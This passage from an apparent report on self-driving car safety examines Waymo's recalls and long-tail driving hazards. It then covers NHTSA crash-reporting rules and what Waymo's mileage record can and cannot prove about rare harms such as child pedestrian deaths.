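In one of the autumn incidents, a Waymo car tried to pass a California Highway Patrol car that was weaving across the lanes with its lights on. Police use this maneuver, called a "traffic break", to hold back traffic while someone clears the road ahead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the United States and, on 19 November, filed a new recall. The company said that nobody had been hurt and that it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Staying off freeways prevents this failure completely, whereas the weather limits could not completely prevent the failures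 in floods. But it also means the cars get no more experience with the closures they need to learn to handle.

### The long tail

Waymo filed another recall that day, over cars that stopped obeying an officer directing traffic. In 2025 it had recalled 1,212 vehicles after at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Including the one for school buses, Waymo's recalls have covered five kinds of hazard in about a year and a half, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

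If engineers rank driving situations by frequency, a few common ones account for nearly all driving, and a very long list of rare ones makes up the rest. They call the rare ones the long tail. Each is too rare to supply much data, but a large fleet often encounters one of them.

Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, or 208 million a year, which is twice Waymo's rate in autumn 2025. It would meet a hazard that occurs once in ten million miles about every two and a half weeks. The table adds more and less frequent hazards, and assumes that hazards ten times rarer come in ten times as many kinds. All the figures are invented.

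| How often a car meets each hazard | Number of kinds | Encounters per kind each year | Encounters with all kinds each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million miles | 10 | 208 | 2,080 |
| Once in 10 million miles | 100 | 21 | 2,080 |
| Once in 100 million miles | 1,000 | 2 | 2,080 |

This fleet meets about 17 rare hazards a day. Its engineers could remove a third of the danger by solving ten problems, each with hundreds of examples a year to learn from. Removing the next third would take 100 solutions, and the last third 1,000, with two examples of each problem a year. No one knows how fast the number of kinds of hazard really grows as they get rarer, but that largely determines whether fixing faults one at a time can succeed.

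Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one of these hazards about every three years, but would meet any particular hazard in the middle row only once in 830 years. Human drivers therefore have to handle such hazards without practice. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break in California confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because he guessed that an officer swerving with the lights on did not want anyone to pass.

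### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng explain why more driving is a poor fix. Safety-critical events are rare, and a driving scene has a huge number of variables, such as the position and speed of everyone nearby. Almost all the data a car collects therefore contains no information about these events, and a network trained on it gets a weak signal with a lot of noise.

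A ten-second recording at 25 mph covers about 0.07 miles, so a hazard met once in ten million miles appears in roughly one recording in 144 million. For independent events, the relative error in an estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of events observed, so an estimate accurate to about 10% requires 100 events, or a billion miles of driving. The fleet in the example would need almost five years to drive that far, and its software would change many times during that period.

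As a self-driving system improves, engineers need more driving to find its remaining failures. When they halve the failure rate, the fleet has to drive twice as far to produce the next hundred failures for them to study. This would be true even if there were only one kind of hazard, but there are many rare kinds, and engineers face the same problem with each.

Liu and Feng discuss several approaches to this problem. One is to train and test on data in which dangerous events are much more common than on the road. In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues showed that a simulator can speed up safety testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times if it discards uneventful driving and trains other road users to create dangerous situations. This helps with hazards that someone has thought to include, but a simulator without floods or traffic breaks will not produce either. Another approach is to make dangerous encounters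 rarer, as Waymo tries to do with its weather limits. The most ambitious is to build software that can reason about situations it has never seen.

### Testing with unknown objects

Ordinary benchmarks can't measure that last ability, because they score a detector on the classes it was trained to find. Researchers have built separate tests for unfamiliar objects, the best known of which is *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), by Chan, Lis and colleagues. A typical entrant is a network trained on 19 familiar classes, such as road, car and person. It has to score how likely each pixel in an image is to belong to something else. One part has 100 test images of objects such as animals and unusual vehicles anywhere in the scene, while another covers only obstacles on the road ahead.

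By 2024, the best methods had an average precision above 90% in both parts. *CODA* (2022), by Li, Chen and colleagues, contains 1,500 real driving scenes with unusual objects. Standard detectors trained on ordinary driving data had an average detection rate of at most 12.8% on these scenes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is measured by pixels and the second by boxes, but the contrast suggests that methods designed to look for unknown objects do far better than ordinary detectors.

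Even a perfect score on these tests would have done little to prevent the Waymo recalls. The car in San Antonio had detected the water. In other cases, Waymo's cars misinterpreted the arrangement or movement of traffic cones and police cars, which are familiar objects. An empty lane behind a row of cones contains no unusual pixels. Like the pedestrian benchmarks, these tests use single images and cover only perception.

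Newer datasets also test how software chooses a path. In 2025, Waymo released WOD-E2E, about 12 hours of recordings in 4,021 segments, selected for situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Software receives the camera images and a route, and proposes a path for the next five seconds. People have rated several possible paths for each scene, and the software scores up to 10 points, with more points for being closer to a path they rated highly. This scoring would penalise a path into a closed lane. But the car never drives the proposed path, so the test cannot show whether the software would recover from an early mistake.

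### Models that combine vision and language

A model trained on text as well as images may have learned that cones close a lane and that floodwater can carry off a car. That might help it handle a scene missing from its driving data, much as Hogan handled the traffic break. The first large contest on WOD-E2E supports this idea. Poutine, a vision-language model with three billion parameters that Rowe and colleagues presented in 2025, won with a score of 7.99 on the test scenes. An earlier version scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, where the path the recorded car took scored 8.13.

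The win does not show that language made the difference, because Rowe and colleagues also trained the final model directly on a few hundred scenes with human ratings, the measure that decided the contest. An average over many scenes can also hide disastrous choices in a few, just as an overall miss rate can hide a higher miss rate for children.

Waymo's experience in 2026 is a reason for caution, because its cars drove into floods and closed lanes even though the company had said in December 2025 that its driving software included a vision-language model for interpreting strange scenes. Waymo has not disclosed what the model output in any of these incidents. The model may have misinterpreted the scene, produced its output too late or been overridden by the planner. Publishing its output for the 11 closed-lane cases of autumn 2026 would help show which of these happened.

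## The US crash-reporting order and the failures it misses

NHTSA first issued the Standing General Order in 2021 because the agency had no consistent way of learning about crashes that involved driving software. Reports filed under the order are now the main public record of such crashes, but many of the failures described so far fall outside it. For example, Waymo must tell NHTSA when one of its cars hits and damages a traffic cone, but not when a car drives between two cones into a closed freeway lane without crashing.

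### What companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It requires reports only from the companies that NHTSA names, currently 106 carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators; owners do not have to report. A crash is covered if the software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began, and the reporting deadline is counted from the day the company learns of the crash.

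| Most serious outcome | Automated driving system | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| An airbag inflates | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | 5 days | no report |
| Damage of more than $1,000 | 15th of the next month | no report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | no report |
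| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the car | no report | no report |
| No impact at all | no report | no report |

Waymo therefore had to report the collision with the girl in Santa Monica, even though she did not need to go to hospital. A company must also report a crash that its car contributed to without touching anyone, for instance by braking so sharply that another driver swerved into a cyclist. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. It fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 for omitting from its reports that its car had dragged the woman in San Francisco.

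Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. That is a good reason for the longer deadline. Dropping minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car is harder to defend, because it removes some of the evidence of phantom braking, such as when a car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind dents its bumper.

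Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written account of the crash. In the written account, they must mark the words they want withheld. Without the software version, an outside investigator cannot tell whether an update caused or fixed a fault. If the account is withheld, the investigator may learn that a car hit a pedestrian but not how.

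### Thousands of reports and no rate

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimates that it will receive reports each year on about 5,400 crashes involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving driver assistance. The agency says the driver-assistance figure is consistent with the number it has received under the current rules. These totals don't show that driver assistance is safer, because its makers don't report minor crashes and companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive.

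Mileage alone would not make the counts comparable, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns about.

The figures in this table are invented and assume that every crash is serious enough to report.

| Fleet | Miles driven (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Share the company learns about | Reports |
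|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 100 | 1.0 | 100% | 100 |
| Car A, which sends crash data to its maker | 1,000 | 0.5 | 80% | 400 |
| Car B, which sends none | 1,000 | 1.0 | 10% | 100 |

Car A crashes half as often as Car B but produces four times as many reports. The robotaxis have 1.0 reports per million miles, Car A has 0.4 and Car B has 0.1, so Car B looks safest although it crashes as often as the robotaxis. NHTSA warns of this effect on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

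In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add a mileage reporting requirement to the order. It called the order an early-warning system, not a means of comparing companies, and said it could ask for mileage when it investigates. Some faults justify an investigation after one report, whatever the mileage, such as a car driving on with a person underneath. But NHTSA cannot tell from crash counts alone whether a software update has made a fault rarer, since the fleet may have grown or shrunk in the meantime.

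### Crashes the carmaker doesn't hear about

A robotaxi operator soon learns of nearly every crash, because it monitors its cars and has to retrieve the damaged ones, but the maker of a privately owned car may never hear of one. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted it.

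Ford collected data from the car in Philadelphia through two programmes. The NTSB found that one had recorded nothing from the crash trip, and the other had stopped recording 23 seconds before the car hit a stationary vehicle at about 72 mph. According to Ford, the car also dialled 911 automatically, with a recorded message that would have announced a frontal crash. So the car had the technology to detect the crash, but Ford had not designed its data programmes to find crashes it would have to report.

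The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports suggests that any company able to receive data from its cars should have to check that data for crashes. NHTSA replied that a company already has to act on information from any source, including the press. That requirement covers companies that ignore information they receive, but it doesn't address crashes that companies never hear about. The current rule also gives carmakers a reason not to collect crash data, because a company that knows about more crashes must report more and then looks worse in the public counts.

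Tesla collects far more data than most carmakers, but NHTSA doubts that its reports are complete. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit because Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said the fault had been fixed, Claims Journal reported. Tesla had also been late to report the fatal poor-visibility crash of November 2023.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, lists more than 100 reports that may have been late. In it, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data and why the company had not reported a crash that, according to The Independent, killed four people. The letter doesn't establish that Tesla had to report that crash, or that the company hid any crashes. A technical fault could explain all the delays, but if a fault can keep crashes out of the record for months,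 the absence of reports is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Tesla answered on 21 November 2025 and, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of its answer. No finding from the audit appears to be public as of December 2026.

### Other ways failures come to light

Even complete crash reports would omit most of the behaviour that worries NHTSA. Its inquiry into whether Tesla's FSD breaks traffic laws drew on 62 complaints, four media reports and only 14 reports under the order. A car that runs a red light usually doesn't hit anyone, so there is often no crash to report. In July 2026 the agency also warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Such interference may do grave harm without a collision, for example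 by delaying an ambulance.

When NHTSA opened its inquiry into Cruise in 2023, it did not know how many pedestrian incidents the company had had, 404 Media reported. The agency had to rely partly on video posted by the public. The table shows what this and other sources have revealed, and where each is weak.

| Route | What it revealed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company monitoring | A rise in Waymo cars passing stopped school buses | Failures the software doesn't register, and anything the company keeps to itself |
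| School-bus cameras | 24 Waymo passes in Austin by mid-January 2026 | Districts without cameras, and cars that stop correctly |
| Police citations | 12 passes that Waymo linked to its software defect | Violations that lead to no ticket, including the first known pass |
| Videos by passengers and bystanders | A Cruise car accelerating into an occupied crosswalk | Events nobody films, and what the software had detected |
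| Leaked documents | Cruise's weakness at telling children from adults | Problems nobody wrote down, and results that would put a memo in context |
| Campaigners' tests | A Tesla hitting a child-sized mannequin beside a school bus | How often the failure happens in ordinary traffic |

All of these routes are better at catching obvious failures. People notice a car that drives past a bus in front of a camera, but not one that passes a hidden child a little too fast, unless the child runs out. The company could find the second kind of failure if it chose to look, because the car's recordings show its speed and what blocked its view.

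Where two routes cover the same failures, investigators can estimate how many both have missed. Ecologists use the method to count animals. Suppose a district's cameras record 24 illegal passes, the company's own log contains 30, and 18 appear in both. The log then contains 18 of the 24 passes on camera, or 75%. If it catches the same share of all passes, the true total is 30 / 0.75 = 40. In general,

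estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

The cameras and the log together contain 36 different passes, so about four are missing from both. The method assumes that the cameras and the log record passes independently. If the company adds a pass to its log only because the district complained about it, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. NHTSA could make such estimates by comparing companies' logs with camera footage, complaints and police records, and could publish the totals without revealing anyone's software.

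### California and Europe

California has covered more failures without a crash than the federal order. Under testing rules dating from 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report within ten days any collision that caused damage or injury. Companies also filed yearly totals of test miles and of "disengagements", times when the software gave up control or the test driver took over. The mileage made it possible to calculate rates, but disengagements were hard to compare because cautious test drivers take over more often than bold ones.

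Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV, which can restrict or suspend its permit. If a driverless car illegally passes a school bus and an officer learns of it, the violation can therefore enter the state's records even if nobody gets hurt. The law doesn't cover driver-assistance systems, because a Tesla owner using FSD is legally the driver and gets the ticket.

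UN Regulation No. 171, which European authorities apply to driver assistance, requires a manufacturer to notify the authority that approved its system "as soon as practical" of any "safety-critical occurrence" it becomes aware of. An occurrence counts if the system was on at any point in the previous five seconds, compared with 30 seconds in the United States. The five-second window misses a crash if the driver switched the system off eight seconds earlier to escape a situation the system had created, though the 30-second window includes some crashes for which the driver alone was to blame. Like the US order, the regulation doesn't cover crashes the manufacturer never learns about.

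### The dispute over disclosure

Carmakers want a narrower order. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which is also suing over the automatic braking standard, argues that NHTSA should drop driver assistance from the order entirely and adopt the five-second window. About half of new vehicles now offer Level 2 steering, so the number of crashes to check keeps growing. The Alliance says NHTSA counts only the hours companies spend on the reports they file, even though they must first examine every crash they hear of. Under an older reporting rule, carmakers submitted about 18,000 claims and notices a year.

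The Alliance is probably right that NHTSA's estimate is too low, but the cost is small. NHTSA puts the labour cost at $2.4 million a year for the whole industry, or about 15 cents for each of the roughly 15.7 million vehicles sold in the United States for the 2025 model year. If the true cost were ten times that much, it would be about $1.50 per vehicle.

The industry's objection to raw counts is stronger. The Alliance says the data lack the context needed for valid comparisons, and the invented fleets above show how misleading raw counts can be. But this is a better reason to add mileage and crash notification than to collect less data. Excluding driver assistance would remove the misleading comparison, but it would also remove a source that NHTSA says has informed numerous investigations.

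Companies can reasonably withhold some crash details as trade secrets. A full account might reveal how a planner weighs one hazard against another, and a rival could exploit a list of conditions in which the software fails. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but thinks what happened on a public road should almost never be confidential. Companies could meet both concerns by publishing the movements of the vehicles and people while withholding the software's internal calculations. The NTSB's account of the Santa Monica collision describes the scene without disclosing any of Waymo's code.

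Some advocates of wider reporting want to include near misses. Consumer Reports found in January 2026 that 89% of 2,228 American adults wanted self-driving companies to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety. There is also a statistical argument for counting near misses. The relative error in an estimated rate of rare events is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so it is about 50% for four collisions and about 5% for 400 near misses. If near misses and collisions have the same causes, NHTSA could use near misses to detect a worsening fault long before collisions became frequent enough to reveal it.

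NHTSA refused in May 2026, partly because companies would also have to report "successful automated interventions". A robotaxi that brakes hard and stops short of a child may have worked correctly. A useful rule would have to specify measurable events, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 15 mph, and companies would have to apply it in the same way. Companies would still not report a close pass if no sensor detected the child. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so both sides will be able to argue their case again.

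Aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names and other identifying details before releasing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

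A similar scheme for cars could take reports from companies, which might share more about near misses if competitors and journalists could not identify them. It would be a poor substitute for public crash reports, because Cruise showed that a company's account of a crash can be unreliable when its reputation is at stake. The scheme might be more useful for reports from individual employees. Cruise staff who worried about the risk to children or knew about the dragging could have used a confidential channel to tell someone outside the company without leaking to the press.

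## Waymo's mileage record and what it can prove about rare harms

Under its order, NHTSA collects crash reports but not the mileage needed to turn them into rates. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about common harms but little evidence about the rarest ones, such as the death of a child on foot, which happens only about once in every 19 billion miles of American driving.

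### The record to June 2026

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
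| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, a standard calculation for rare events, to Waymo's counts and treating the human figure as exactly known. They therefore account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes. If the human figure is wrong, the true reduction could lie outside them.

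*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, introduced the method. It covered 7.14 million miles and found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. Those miles are less than 3% of today's total, so the old and new results are almost independent, and they agree. A second paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Waymo, and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

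The reduction in serious injuries has since grown, to 92% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles and 94% in its update at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). These percentages imply that the count stayed at about three while the fleet drove another 100 million miles. Chance could explain this without any improvement in the software, because even at the earlier rate there was about a one-in-six chance of no new serious crash over that distance. The count may also rise later, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm a serious injury and marks a case "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time.

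### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human crash rates are based on police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but dividing human crashes by human miles would make its crash rate look twice as high as theirs.

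The researchers then correct for location, because Waymo's cars drive mostly in the denser parts of a city, where crashes are more common. They divide the map into small cells and weight the human crash rate in each by the miles Waymo drives there. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

The last step allows for crashes that drivers never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply this correction to crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

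The benchmark does not adjust for time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is biased against a fleet that drives more at night than the public does and in favor of one that drives less at night. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, as police records do for human drivers. If a robotaxi caused a crash by stopping suddenly but was not hit, the crash would not count against Waymo.

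### Outside checks

The best independent check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research body. It reviewed federal reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles and judged that only 22% were serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, almost exactly the figure Waymo itself reports.

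The IIHS result depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes were reportable. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, its rate would still have been 37% lower than that of human drivers. The results also vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where IIHS warned that the sample was small. These figures include crashes without injuries, so they do not contradict the much larger reductions in injuries that Waymo reports for the same cities, but they suggest that Waymo is better at preventing injuries than minor collisions.

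Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on Waymo's crash reports, because they are filed by people seeking payment. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

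Neither check compares Waymo with professional drivers, and Waymo says no public data allow such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) made a narrower comparison, between driverless cars in San Francisco and human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers, and Cruise had a much higher one. The data covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that this kind of analysis can produce a bad result for a robotaxi company.

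Researchers can also compare the mix of crashes without knowing the mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to NHTSA. If a company reduces one type of crash by more than it reduces crashes overall, that type makes up a smaller share of its remaining crashes. In the injury data, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up 39% of the total for human drivers and 8% for Waymo. Front-to-rear collisions make up 17% for human drivers and 48% for Waymo. These are Waymo's main source of injuries, although it has fewer of them than expected over the same mileage (88 against 169).

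### Objections to the comparison

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, raises several objections in The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. One is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo concedes that this explains part of the benefit, but replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. The pedestrian figures support this reply, because empty seats don't protect pedestrians.

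The group also points out that Waymo's total mileage was only about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. This is a poor objection to the injury figures, because the precision of Waymo's rate depends on how many crashes it has had, not on how far everyone else drives. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. The shortage of miles is a problem for measuring harms that Waymo's cars have encountered once or never, but it would be just as bad if Americans drove half as much.

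A stronger objection is that the average human driver is a low standard because the average includes drunk drivers. Alcohol-impaired driving accounts for 30% of American road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Without that figure, only a rough comparison is possible. If 30% of the 58 expected serious crashes also involved alcohol, removing them while keeping the total mileage the same would leave about 41. Waymo's three would be 93% fewer. Waymo's model of an always-attentive driver sets a higher standard, but it applies to individual conflicts and does not yield a crash rate.

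Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The benchmark accounts for this by using the same cities, but the result can't be extended to snow, country lanes or freeways. On freeways, Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in 2026.

### How many miles are enough?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Google's self-driving fleet then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. In the simplest case, where the cars never have a fatal crash, the rule of three puts the required miles at about 3 divided by the death rate they have to match. Americans then suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so matching that rate would take 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles, without a death. A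 fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe enough by test driving alone before releasing them.

Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week, or 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it can drive that far only because it has already put thousands of cars into public service, so anyone who shares the road with them bears the risk while the evidence is still being collected.

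Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to the required number, but at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. *Data*, a Tucson newspaper's article on Waymo in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell and was killed by another car. Nothing in the article suggests the Waymo was to blame, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

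Each death raises the mileage needed. With one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the 2025 rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is lower, Waymo would need about 430 million miles with one death and 570 million with two. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths.

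Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires data on 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years at Waymo's pace.

### The same sum for children on foot

In 2024, drivers in the United States killed 172 pedestrians aged 14 or younger, according to NHTSA's *Children* (2026), and Americans drove 3,294 billion miles. That is one death per 19.2 billion miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 57 billion miles without killing a child pedestrian to show that it is no worse than the national average.

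| Harm | Miles per event, US average | Miles needed without an event | Years at 4 million miles a week | Events expected in 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any road death (2025) | 91 million | 272 million | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Pedestrian death | 465 million | 1.4 billion | 6.7 | 0.58 |
| Child pedestrian injured | 498 million | 1.5 billion | 7.2 | 0.54 |
| Child pedestrian death | 19.2 billion | 57 billion | 276 | 0.014 |

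The last column shows why a record of no child pedestrian deaths would be weak evidence of Waymo's safety. Average human drivers would have a 98.6% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without killing a child pedestrian. If Waymo's cars have also killed none over that distance, their record rules out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate more than about 210 times the national average.

Injuries are more common but still too rare for this test. Waymo has injured at least one child on foot, the girl in Santa Monica. At the national average rate, the expected number would be 0.54. If she is the only child injured, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a twentieth of the national average to ten times that average.

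### Why the national average misleads

The national average spreads children's deaths over all driving, including on freeways, where children almost never walk. Cars meet far more pedestrians on the streets where Waymo operates. Waymo's benchmark of 93 pedestrian injuries works out to one per 2.9 million miles, while the 71,635 national pedestrian injuries in NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) work out to one per 46 million. Even without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes, the rate on Waymo's streets is about eleven times the national rate.

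This changes the calculation for injured children, who make up 9% of injured pedestrians nationally. If the share is the same on Waymo's streets, human drivers would have injured about 8.6 children over Waymo's mileage, not 0.54. Waymo's cars have injured seven pedestrians of all ages. If two or fewer were children, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but if three or more were, chance could not be ruled out. Waymo could make this test possible by publishing the ages of the seven. The share on Waymo's streets may be lower than 9%, because city centres may have fewer children and few children are out late at night, when robotaxis are busy.

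Even if the death rate on Waymo's streets were also eleven times the national average, the company would need to drive more than five billion miles, which would take about 26 years.

The number of times a car passes a child would be a better denominator than miles. Of the children killed on foot, 69% died away from intersections and 28% died between 3 and 6 pm. A fleet that avoided residential streets in the afternoon would have a low death rate per mile even if it handled children badly. NHTSA's count leaves out children on scooters or in strollers, and crashes in many private driveways and car parks. A robotaxi that picks up families at home will encounter these children too.

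Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets, including crashes that injured pedestrians. It also supports the claim of a large reduction in serious injuries, though that result depends on only three crashes. The record is too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, and far too short to show whether they kill fewer children. It also cannot show how well they obey a school bus's stop arm, because illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash.

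### Many versions, one record

All these calculations treat the fleet as a single driver with a constant crash rate, but Waymo keeps changing the software. The pooled rate is an average over versions, weighted by the miles each has driven. A new version, like the one that led cars to pass stopped school buses, starts with no miles.

The average can also hide a bad software update. If cars running the update drove a tenth of the miles and had twice the usual rate of injury crashes, Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.74 per million miles. The reduction would fall from 82% to 80%, a change that would be easy to miss.

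Waymo defends pooling by saying that smaller groups of miles give less certain results, and that researchers who study emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. These are good reasons to use the pooled figure to judge how Waymo's cars have affected road safety so far, but they don't make it a test of the version now on the road.

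How long such a test takes depends on what the new version is compared with. Human drivers would cause a crash with a serious injury about every 4.7 million miles on Waymo's streets, so 14 million miles without one would show that the new version is better than human drivers. The fleet drives that far in three and a half weeks. To show that the new version is no worse than Waymo's own record of three such crashes in 271 million miles, the fleet would have to drive roughly another 270 million miles without one. That would take 16 months, and Waymo would have updated the software many times by then.

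Some of the old evidence still applies after a software update. If the sensors, brakes and tyres are the same, their failure rates carry over. Old recordings also show how often children run into the road and how fast they move, which doesn't depend on the software. Engineers can replay those scenes with the new version, though the people in a recording can't react if the new software drives differently.

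Waymo's history of updates is evidence of how well it checks them. But even if 20 releases in a row had turned out to be safe and the next came from the same process, the chance that it was unsafe could still be as high as 14% under the rule for clean scores. A company needs many safe releases before its history alone can justify trust in the next one.

Analysts can also give partial weight to miles driven before a software update. If Waymo had driven 230 million miles before an update and 40 million since, and each older mile counted as a quarter of a mile, the record would count as about 98 million miles. Actuaries use a related idea called credibility, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies to insurance for automated vehicles whose operating limits change. The weight is difficult to choose because it can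 differ by task. If the update changed only how the software handles buses, the weight might be close to one for braking on a wet road and zero for stopping at a school bus.

### Milder events as stand-ins

Minor crashes, like near misses, happen more often than serious crashes, so their rate can be measured reliably sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in crash rates at the two lowest of four severity levels. Waymo used those rates to track improvements in its software.

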